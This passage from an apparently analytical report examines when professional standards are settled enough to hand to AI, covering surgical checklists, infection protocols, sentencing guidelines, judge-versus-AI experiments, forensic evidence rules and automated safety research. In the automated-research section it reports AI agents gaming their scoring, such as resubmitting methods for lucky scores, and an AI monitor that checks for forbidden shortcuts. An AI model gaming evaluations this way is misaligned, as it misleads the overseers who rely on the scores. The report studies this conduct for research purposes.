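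Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% (about 56 deaths) to 0.8% (about 32), in two groups of nearly 4,000 patients each. Many health systems then adopted the checklist, including Ontario's, which required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it.

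*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after, and found almost no improvement.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Operations | 7,688 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
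| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Source of the data | Trained collectors at each hospital | Routine health records |
| Introduction | Local leaders, training and feedback on weaknesses | Each hospital's own arrangements |

The two results on deaths conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That rules out the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals but is consistent with a worthwhile reduction of up to a fifth. Most of the drop in the eight-hospital study came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Before the checklist, patients in Ontario were already less likely to die than patients in those four hospitals, so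 there were fewer deaths to prevent.

The results for complications are harder to reconcile. Complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the richer hospitals, which is unlikely to be chance, but hardly changed in Ontario. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape suggested that many teams there weren't really using the checklist. Hospitals reported using it for nearly every operation, but a team can tick the boxes without having the conversations, much as Degani and Wiener's pilots replied without looking. Leape's explanation is plausible, but supporters of any checklist could use it to explain away any failure. To test it, someone would have to watch operations and measure how well teams used the checklist before finding out how the patients fared.

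Haynes and colleagues measured six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision. Teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. At one hospital, the share of patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist plausibly helped there by getting staff to do something known to work. But at another hospital, teams had already done all six steps for 94% of patients and continued to do so, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The measured steps can't explain that drop, but better teamwork, chance, or the staff's knowledge that they were in a study might. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the overall results, but staff without an observer still knew that someone was counting complications.

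Neither study had a comparison group that went without the checklist over the same period. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) came closer to this in two Norwegian hospitals, where they introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been chance. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) reviewed three analyses that pooled studies of the checklist. All three linked it to fewer deaths and complications, but he rated confidence in them "critically low", partly because most of the underlying studies were observational. The checklist probably helps, particularly where teams have been skipping steps that work, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

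### The same protocol in Michigan and England

Intensive-care staff often place a catheter called a central line in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. In 2004, hospitals in Michigan began a program to prevent these infections based on five practices:

- Washing hands
- Cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine
- Using full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes, when inserting the line
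- Preferring the vein under the collarbone
- Removing lines that the patient no longer needs

Infection rates in 103 intensive-care units fell by 66%, according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*.

From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat this success in more than 200 intensive care units through a program called Matching Michigan. By the end, adult units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use, close to Michigan's 1.4. But the units had joined in four groups, so researchers could compare those already in the program with those still waiting. Infections were falling at the same rate in the waiting units. Infections that patients had acquired outside intensive care, where the program wasn't operating, were also falling at that rate.

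Matching Michigan would have looked like a great success if its evaluation had only compared results before and after the program. The original program's evaluation relied on that weaker kind of comparison, but a later randomized trial elsewhere in the United States found that hospitals using the program improved faster than the general trend.

In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) tried to find out why the English program had added so little. They spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were taking part. One of the 17 transformed its practice, five stepped up what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. England's health department had been promoting much the same procedures since 2007, so most units had little new to learn. Many staff also saw the program as one more order from the government. Michigan's teams had met every six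 months and seemed to feel part of a shared campaign, while English units attended two training events and rarely dealt with one another afterwards.

Even counting infections required agreed definitions. At one training session, microbiologists argued over when to attribute an infection to the line. Michigan's organizers had asked for counts from infection-control staff outside the intensive-care unit, while English units chose their own counting method. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% fall in infections in adult units but notes that detection, diagnosis and reporting varied substantially. England later set up a standard national system for counting these infections.

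Anyone giving a protocol to an AI system would have to consider how much of the protocol's success came from its text. Software can remind a doctor to use full sterile barriers, and with a camera it might check that the doctor did. It would be less likely to reproduce what Dixon-Woods and colleagues think mattered in Michigan, such as doctors persuading other doctors.

### The evidence behind medical guidelines

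Good evidence supports hand washing and sterile barriers, but many written recommendations lack it. Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues (2019) examined 2,930 recommendations in 26 current guidelines from the main American heart associations. Guideline panels grade the evidence for each recommendation. Level A means several randomized trials or a pooled analysis of them, level B means a single randomized trial or non-randomized studies, and level C means mainly expert opinion or small studies.

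In American heart guidelines, 8.5% of recommendations had level A evidence, 50% had level B and 41.5% had level C. In European heart guidelines, 14.2% had level A. The American level A share hadn't risen since a similar count a decade earlier. Cardiologists run more large trials than most specialists, so the share may well be lower in other fields.

A low grade doesn't make a recommendation wrong. Nobody will run a trial in which doctors withhold electric shocks from patients whose hearts have stopped beating properly, because the shocks obviously help. A panel may also add level C advice to cover details that no researcher would bother to test. But putting expert opinion into a written recommendation adds no evidence that the experts are right.

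In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), researchers found that the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

The study shows that doctors can adopt a practice widely and still be mistaken about it. The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results.

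In 2001, researchers at a single Belgian hospital reported that using insulin to keep intensive care patients' blood sugar close to normal reduced deaths. Professional bodies began recommending this tight control, and hospitals wrote protocols specifying how much insulin nurses should give for each reading. In 2009, the NICE-SUGAR trial compared tight with looser control in about 6,000 patients in several countries. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of the others.

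Under the tight insulin protocol, each patient's blood sugar quickly showed whether a dose had worked, but only a large trial could reveal that the target was wrong. Insulin dosing would still have looked like an excellent task to delegate, because the procedure was explicit, readings arrived promptly, and an auditor could have checked every dose. An AI system that followed the protocol more faithfully than busy nurses could have done more harm than they did.

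### How long recommendations last

One possible sign that written advice is settled is that it survives revision. Mark Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 recommendations of the strongest class from American heart guidelines into the next edition. Panels kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9%, and dropped 11%. Laura Martínez García and colleagues (2014) checked recommendations in Spanish guidelines against newer research and estimated that about one in five was out of date after three years.

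Survival time is an attractive measure because anyone with the old editions can calculate it without asking experts how sure they are. It could also help set a review date. A hospital that lets AI apply a guideline needs to be able to withdraw a recommendation quickly when a trial overturns it, and would want to know how often that happens.

Neuman and colleagues' breakdown by type of evidence shows a problem with the measure, though. Panels kept about 90% of the recommendations based on several randomized trials, 81% of those based on opinion, and 74% of those based on one trial or on observational studies. If recommendations lasted only because the evidence for them was good, panels should have kept those based on opinion least often. Much of the opinion may have been common sense, but a recommendation can also last because nobody tests it.

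Counting the serious tests a recommendation has survived would be more informative than measuring how long it has stood. Suppose two recommendations have both stood for 15 years. Three large trials could have overturned the first but didn't, and nobody has studied the second, so only the first has had much chance to fail. The count would still favor questions that are easy to test in trials, and it would mean little for a choice between goals, such as whether to prolong life or reduce suffering.

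### Sentencing guidelines

In the 1980s, the United States wrote sentencing guidelines to reduce the kind of disagreement that the 1974 study had found among federal judges. The guidelines took effect in 1987. A judge works out an offense level from 1 to 43, places the defendant in one of six criminal history categories, and looks up a range of months in a table. Robbery, for instance, starts at level 20. The judge adds levels if the robber used a gun and subtracts some if the robber accepts responsibility. For a defendant with little or no criminal record, level 20 gives a range of 33 to 41 months. Judges could depart from the range only for limited reasons.

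James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) measured the guidelines' effect by comparing judges in the same courthouse who, like the asylum judges, received cases more or less at random. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17% (4.9 months) before the guidelines and about 11% (3.9 months) afterwards.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory because judges had been raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. Judges still had to calculate the range but no longer had to follow it. Crystal Yang (2014) matched about 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges roughly doubled after the ruling. Judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system, which suggests that some of the earlier judges'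 agreement was habit. Ryan Scott (2010) found a similar change in Boston, where judges' average sentences moved further apart.

Many judges and scholars had objected that the mandatory guidelines produced the wrong kind of uniformity. Stith and José Cabranes, a federal judge, argued in *Fear of Judging* (1998) that the calculations left judges too little room to consider the person being sentenced. The commission that wrote the guidelines had told judges that a defendant's age, education and family responsibilities were not ordinarily relevant. The table could give the same sentencing range to a 19-year-old courier caring for two younger siblings and a 45-year-old courier with no dependents. Better data wouldn't settle whether it should have, because the dispute is about what punishment is for.

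The table could also give very different sentences to people who had done nearly the same thing. For LSD, judges initially had to count the weight of the paper or sugar that carried the drug, so a dealer who sold doses on blotter paper could face a much longer sentence than one who sold the same number in pure form. Judges who applied this rule consistently would have agreed with one another despite the disparity. The commission changed the rule in 1993.

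Written rules also shifted some discretion from judges to prosecutors. When the charge largely determines the sentencing range, the prosecutor who chooses the charge has much of the power the judge used to have. Studies that compare judges don't detect this, because two judges may give identical sentences to two people convicted of the same offense, even though a prosecutor agreed to drop a more serious count against one of them.

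Studies that measure differences between judges cannot show whether sentences suited the defendants. If every judge gave every defendant five years, the measured differences would fall to zero. The larger differences after *Booker* are evidence of inconsistency, but judges may also have begun to properly consider a defendant's youth or family, and a comparison of average sentences would not reveal that improvement. Software could look up the guideline range with almost no risk of error, but someone would still have to decide which differences between defendants should change the sentence.

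## Experiments comparing AI with experts on rule-bound and open questions

Most legal decisions involve some choice about how closely to follow the law. Researchers have compared how judges and AI models make this choice by giving both the same case.

### A car accident and two kinds of law

In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges realistic legal materials and 50 minutes to decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in one state, but both parties lived in another. Only one of the two states capped damages, so the outcome depended on which state's law applied.

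The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The researchers varied three things, each with two versions, and randomly assigned each judge one of the eight combinations:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has an open-ended standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.
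- The accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- The materials made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

Sympathy was legally irrelevant, which leaves four situations with a correct answer.

| | Accident in Kansas, parties live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| **Wyoming court** (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
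| **South Dakota court** (open-ended standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The top row follows directly from Wyoming's rule. The bottom row takes more argument, because the judge must apply an open-ended standard and weigh each state's connection to the dispute. When the dispute is about damages, courts that use this standard usually choose the law of the state where both parties live, since the state where they happened to crash has little stake in what one pays the other. The answer is therefore well supported but not beyond dispute. The Restatement, the legal summary behind the standard, starts with the law of the place of injury and lets other connections outweigh it.

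Overall, the judges followed the law 52% of the time (about 32 of the 61), according to a 2026 paper by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran. They would have scored roughly the same by ignoring the law. For example, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right in two of the table's four situations.

The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the open-ended standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only about 30 judges in each group, the difference would have had to be about 25 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more. In the published version, they describe the evidence as weak at best, both that rules constrain judges more and that the law made any difference.

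Many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. In a 2023 summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman add that judges who were supposed to use the open-ended standard tended instead to apply the law of the place of the accident, as the older rule would require. The judges leaned toward the plaintiff under both kinds of law but didn't favor the more sympathetic party.

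### GPT-5 on the same case

Posner and Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-5. The model reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the open-ended standard.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 could work through the legal materials and find the intended answer. It is weaker evidence about open questions, because a law with open-ended wording can still give a fairly plain answer in a particular case. When two people from the same state crash while traveling, the case is close to a textbook example for the "most significant relationship" test and falls in what Hart called the settled core. If the parties had lived in different states and crashed in a third, the researchers would have had much more trouble deciding which answers to mark as correct. The experiment may also have been in GPT-5's training data, since a draft had been public since 2021.

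AI models can be less consistent on questions about what a word means. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes research by Carissa Chen, who asked 16 commercial models 100 historical questions of legal interpretation in more than 800,000 queries. She found their answers arbitrary and inconsistent over time. She argued that a person asked whether a tomato is a vegetable would probably give the same answer six months later. A court relying on a model for such questions could reach different results depending on when it asked.

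### Sympathy, precedent and fairness

An earlier experiment found that judges were influenced by sympathy, which seemed not to matter in the car accident case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 32 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real war-crimes case from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, or roughly seven of the 16 or so judges assigned to each. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

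Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave this appeal to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested what happens when law and fairness conflict. They ran six experiments with short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from three AI models, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. If a tenant missed a filing deadline by a day because she was in the hospital, for example, many people would give some weight to both the deadline and her reason for missing it. The models mostly didn't balance law and justice in this way. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and tended to disregard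 the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little, though some prompts made them somewhat less rigid.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three and may behave differently. If the pattern persists, whoever writes the instructions decides much of the outcome in advance. For example, a court that told a model to "apply the law" would be choosing strict treatment for every tenant.

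### Mistakes, or departures from bad rules

A judge who departs from the law may have made a mistake, or may have seen that following it would be unjust. In their 2025 paper, Posner and Saran defended the judges on the second ground, arguing that being able to depart from a rule that would produce a bad result is a strength. They also took GPT-4o's resemblance to the students as a hint that it was the worse judge, because professionals presumably judge better than students. But that is the point in dispute, because if good judging means following the law, the students did better than the judges.

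The car accident case offers some support for their defense. Careless mistakes should have favored the two sides about equally, but the judges leaned toward full compensation. Some may have thought it wrong for a cap to reduce an injured person's compensation. Other errors look more like habit. Judges who applied the law of the accident's location under the open-ended standard would sometimes have lowered the damages, and concern for the injured does not easily explain that.

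The war-crimes result is harder to defend. If the judges thought a defendant's character should affect a narrow question of law, they didn't say so in their written opinions, so nobody could challenge that reason. A departure from the law is much easier to accept when the judge states it openly and an appeal court can review it.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by showing judges the legal analysis after they decide and asking whether they want to change their answer. Judges who misread the test probably would, while those who thought the cap unjust probably wouldn't.

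Until someone does this, the 52% figure is a poor measure of how well judges judge, though a reasonable one of how predictably they apply this particular law. People may want predictability from an AI arbitrator, such as the one that now drafts awards in some construction disputes, but they would want it less from a system that decided whether to excuse the tenant.

### Ten failures that AI agents could measure

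AI safety research has both rule-bound and open questions. Researchers can score answers to some with existing tests, while others depend on what experienced people think is worth doing.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents problems of the measurable kind. They chose ten ways in which AI models misbehave, including deceiving users, agreeing with users' false beliefs and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel and repeated these steps for up to 48 hours:

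1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any score.
3. A separate AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent uses the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes.
5. An evaluator scores the trained model, and all the agents can see the result.

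The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% therefore closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each test using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on only the easiest test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

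For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had trained. The agents needed several tests, because when they worked on just one, their gains didn't carry over to others.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

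That comparison favors the agents. They could revise their methods after each result, while the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 the team paid each researcher.

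Some agents also tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but more determined cheating might have been harder to catch.

Delegating this kind of work depends on someone having already decided what counts as deception or flattery and built good tests for it. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that people must still choose which scores are worth raising. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research without such scores is more worrying, because people and AI agents could both overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that a new system is safe.

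### Choosing between research proposals

Deciding which project to pursue is one of the tasks that have no numerical measure of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. An AI system wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

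| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Pairs kept for the final test | 77% |

Chance agreement would be 50%. Discussion helped the retina specialists reach a shared standard, but here it did not bring the two pairs closer overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when researchers had talked and felt strongly confident.

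Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 28% of cases, someone had misread a proposal, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered its question. In another 32%, a researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work or the two researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. The remaining 19% had other causes. Clearer writing could fix the first group of disagreements and experiments could resolve much of the second, but neither would settle how to weigh the criteria.

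For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They counted that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the answers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tries out of 20, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance.

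Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question. Changing the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. These are weaknesses in the models, regardless of the quality of the answers used to score them.

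### A weaker AI or a weaker reference standard

A little algebra can show how much of the gap might come from unreliable answers. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

With agreement of 77%, *a* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then score only 87% on the test, because the researcher who supplied the answers would be wrong about the other 13%. A model that scored 60% would be choosing the better proposal about 64% of the time. So unreliable answers slightly understate the model's ability, but it is still far below the researchers' 87%.

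In the full set of comparisons, however, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. This puts *a* at about 0.62, so even a perfect judge would score only 62%, and a test built from those comparisons could hardly distinguish an excellent judge from a mediocre one. The AI models therefore look weaker on the pairs where researchers mostly agree, but for most of the other pairs the reference standard is too weak to tell.

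Both assumptions are doubtful. If the ten researchers favor the same fashionable topics, they will agree more often than they are right, and a model that disagrees with them may be judging better than they are. If they disagree about what research is for, there may be no fact about which proposal is better. The researchers also judged quickly. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong calculated that each proposal got about ten minutes of reading and discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

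Other studies show similar disagreement. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared an AI model's proposals with ones taken from published papers. By majority vote, each side won 25 comparisons and 10 were ties. The three students were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of the pairs.

Researchers can use later outcomes instead of opinion to judge performance, but the choice of outcome affects who does well. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. This comparison partly measures how well a model predicts academic fashion, although expert reviewers who didn't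 know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI proposals less likely to succeed. *TasteVal* (2026) scored choices about experiments by the experiments' results, and the best model beat the human experts.

Designing a study may be more rule-bound than choosing its question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political scientists largely agree on what makes a study sound, such as ruling out other explanations for a result, but they agree less on which questions matter.

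An organization can also apply its own standard where a field has none. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The result helps Epoch decide what to delegate, but another employer might judge the same work differently.

The two safety studies differed not only in how settled their standards were but also in whether the AI could run experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, so they could succeed even if most of their ideas were poor. A model taking TASTE saw each pair once and couldn't run anything. The agents also did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, which suggests that good initial judgment matters less when trying an idea takes half an hour of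 computing.

A fairer comparison would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and then ask which had been worth doing. This would take months of research for every pair, but it would settle many of the disagreements about whether a technique works. The researchers who disagreed about importance might still disagree after reading the results.

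## Tests of settled standards used by courts and regulators

Courts and regulators can't wait for the ideal experiment, so they have developed their own tests of whether they can rely on a field's claims. A judge has to admit or exclude an expert before the trial ends, and an aviation authority has to approve or refuse an aircraft.

| Test | What someone must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| *Daubert* (US expert evidence) | The expert's method is reliable | The trial judge |
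| Foundational validity (US forensic science) | Examiners get the right answer on test cases | Scientific advisers, who can't bind a court |
| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* (English medical negligence) | Responsible doctors accept the practice and can defend it logically | A judge, after hearing from doctors |
| Clearly established law (US police) | Earlier cases had put the rule beyond debate | A judge |
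| Aircraft certification | Catastrophic failures are extremely improbable | The regulator, often through the manufacturer's staff |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Often the company that provides the system |

### Expert evidence in court

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded an early lie-detector test because the technique hadn't gained "general acceptance" in its field. Most American courts used this standard of admissibility for the next 70 years. It relies entirely on agreement, so a field can qualify just because its own members accept its methods.

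The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had excluded their experts for using methods that the field didn't generally accept. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine the reliability of an expert's method themselves and suggested what to consider:

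- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have its supporters published it and submitted it to peer review?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people carry it out?
- Does the relevant field generally accept it?

This list covers all three signs of a settled standard. General acceptance is a form of agreement, controlling standards are codified protocols, and finding an error rate requires comparing answers with results. But the Court didn't require any of the factors or say how to weigh them, so two judges can reach different conclusions about the same method.

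Judges may also struggle with the scientific factors. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges and found that only about one in 20 could clearly explain what it means for a theory to be testable, and about as few could explain an error rate. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had let juries decide how much an expert's unreliability mattered, when judges should first have decided whether to admit the testimony. The committee, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, amended the rule on experts in 2023 to clarify that judges must make that decision first.

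### Fingerprints and bite marks

Forensic examiners often compare a mark from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect and judge by eye whether the two match. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed seven such methods. The White House (2016) cited wrongful convictions involving forensic science as one reason for the review.

PCAST wanted each method to have "foundational validity", meaning that studies had shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. It argued that when a method depends on human judgment, only a "black-box test" can establish this. In such a test, researchers give examiners marks whose source the researchers know and count how often the examiners are right, without needing to understand how they reach their answers.

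This requirement is stricter than *Daubert*, because a field can't make up for missing tests with other signs that it is well run. Department of Justice slides on the review explain that professional practices can't establish a method's validity because they don't test the method. Three of the seven methods had no suitable tests.

Fingerprint comparison passed. In an FBI-sponsored study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. When the prints came from different people and the examiners reached a firm conclusion, they wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 cases, or about 1 in 600. A study by the Miami-Dade police found 42 wrong matches in 995 such cases, or about 1 in 24, though 35 of them may have been clerical errors.

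PCAST also estimated how high the true rates could plausibly be, given the size of each study. The Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* gives these upper limits as 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, and says the council expected many jurors to be surprised. PCAST wanted jurors to hear the higher figure, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Neither study measures errors in real cases, because the examiners knew they were being studied and may have been more careful than usual.

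About seven months later, Ulery and colleagues showed 72 of the examiners some of the same pairs again. The examiners repeated about nine in ten of their firm conclusions, and nobody repeated a false match. A second examiner should therefore catch many false matches if they don't know what the first concluded. That safeguard was missing in 2004, when an FBI examiner matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match, all knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Spanish police then identified the print as another man's.

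Bite-mark analysis failed a test of agreement among its practitioners, although forensic dentists had a certifying board and decades of experience in court. In 2015, two members of the profession, Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty, showed about 40 certified dentists photographs of 100 injuries. They first asked whether each photograph contained enough evidence to judge whether the injury was a human bite. The dentists agreed unanimously about only four photographs. After two more questions, on whether the injury was a bite and whether individual tooth marks were visible, there were only eight photographs on which at least 90% of the dentists still agreed. PCAST concluded that examiners can neither agree consistently on what is a human bite nor identify the biter with reasonable accuracy (quoted in The Intercept, 2016).

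In real cases, though, forensic dentists have agreed on a match and been wrong. Six of them matched Keith Harward's teeth to bite marks on a rape victim in Virginia. Harward spent 33 years in prison before DNA testing in 2016 identified another man as the attacker.

Courts had let this happen by treating earlier rulings as evidence that the method worked. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court admitted bite-mark testimony while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people from bites. The bite mark in that case was unusually clear, but later courts cited the decision when admitting much poorer evidence. When courts considered whether the method was generally accepted, they mostly heard from forensic dentists, who accepted the method they practiced. Statisticians or skin specialists might have answered differently. Anyone who uses agreement to decide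 whether AI may take over a task also has to choose whom to ask.

PCAST could only advise. The Justice Department rejected its recommendations on what courts should admit, and some judges continued to allow bite-mark testimony.

### Evidence produced by AI

Federal courts have no special rule for AI-generated evidence. If an expert relies on AI, the judge applies Rule 702, the ordinary rule for expert testimony. But a party might instead call a technician who merely "pressed the button", as Furman puts it, to run a facial-recognition search. It isn't clear that the judge must then check whether the system is reliable.

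The evidence committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (Zierman, 2026) quotes the original version, which applied the requirements for experts to any "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Most commenters thought this term was too broad. They were also divided over whether a party should always have to bring an expert to explain the system.

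In May 2026, the committee revised the draft. The new version covers only AI and requires a party to warn its opponent in advance. It ordinarily also requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result reliably, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft guidance suggests that judges consider:

- whether the training data represents the people involved in the case
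- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether independent evaluators have had access to it
- whether someone can reproduce or audit the result

The draft guidance advises judges to exclude most AI evidence when nobody can explain how the system reached its answer. A party can overcome this problem with an expert's account of how the system was trained and with validation studies showing a low error rate. PCAST took a similar approach to fingerprint examiners, whose reasoning is also partly hidden.

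An error rate, however, requires a dependable reference standard. Researchers can test facial recognition on photographs of people whose identities they know. Furman's report also gives the example of a program that compares two works of art for similarity. To validate it, researchers would need to know how similar the works really are, and they could probably learn this only by asking people, who might disagree. A judge who saw a low error rate for the art program would have to find out whose opinions the researchers had counted as correct.

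The rule is far from taking effect. The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft for comment yet, and the law firm Proskauer reports that the committee above it also declined to act in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

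Some commenters told the committee to wait because they saw no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties, especially in criminal cases, are already presenting AI evidence without experts.

### When doctors disagree

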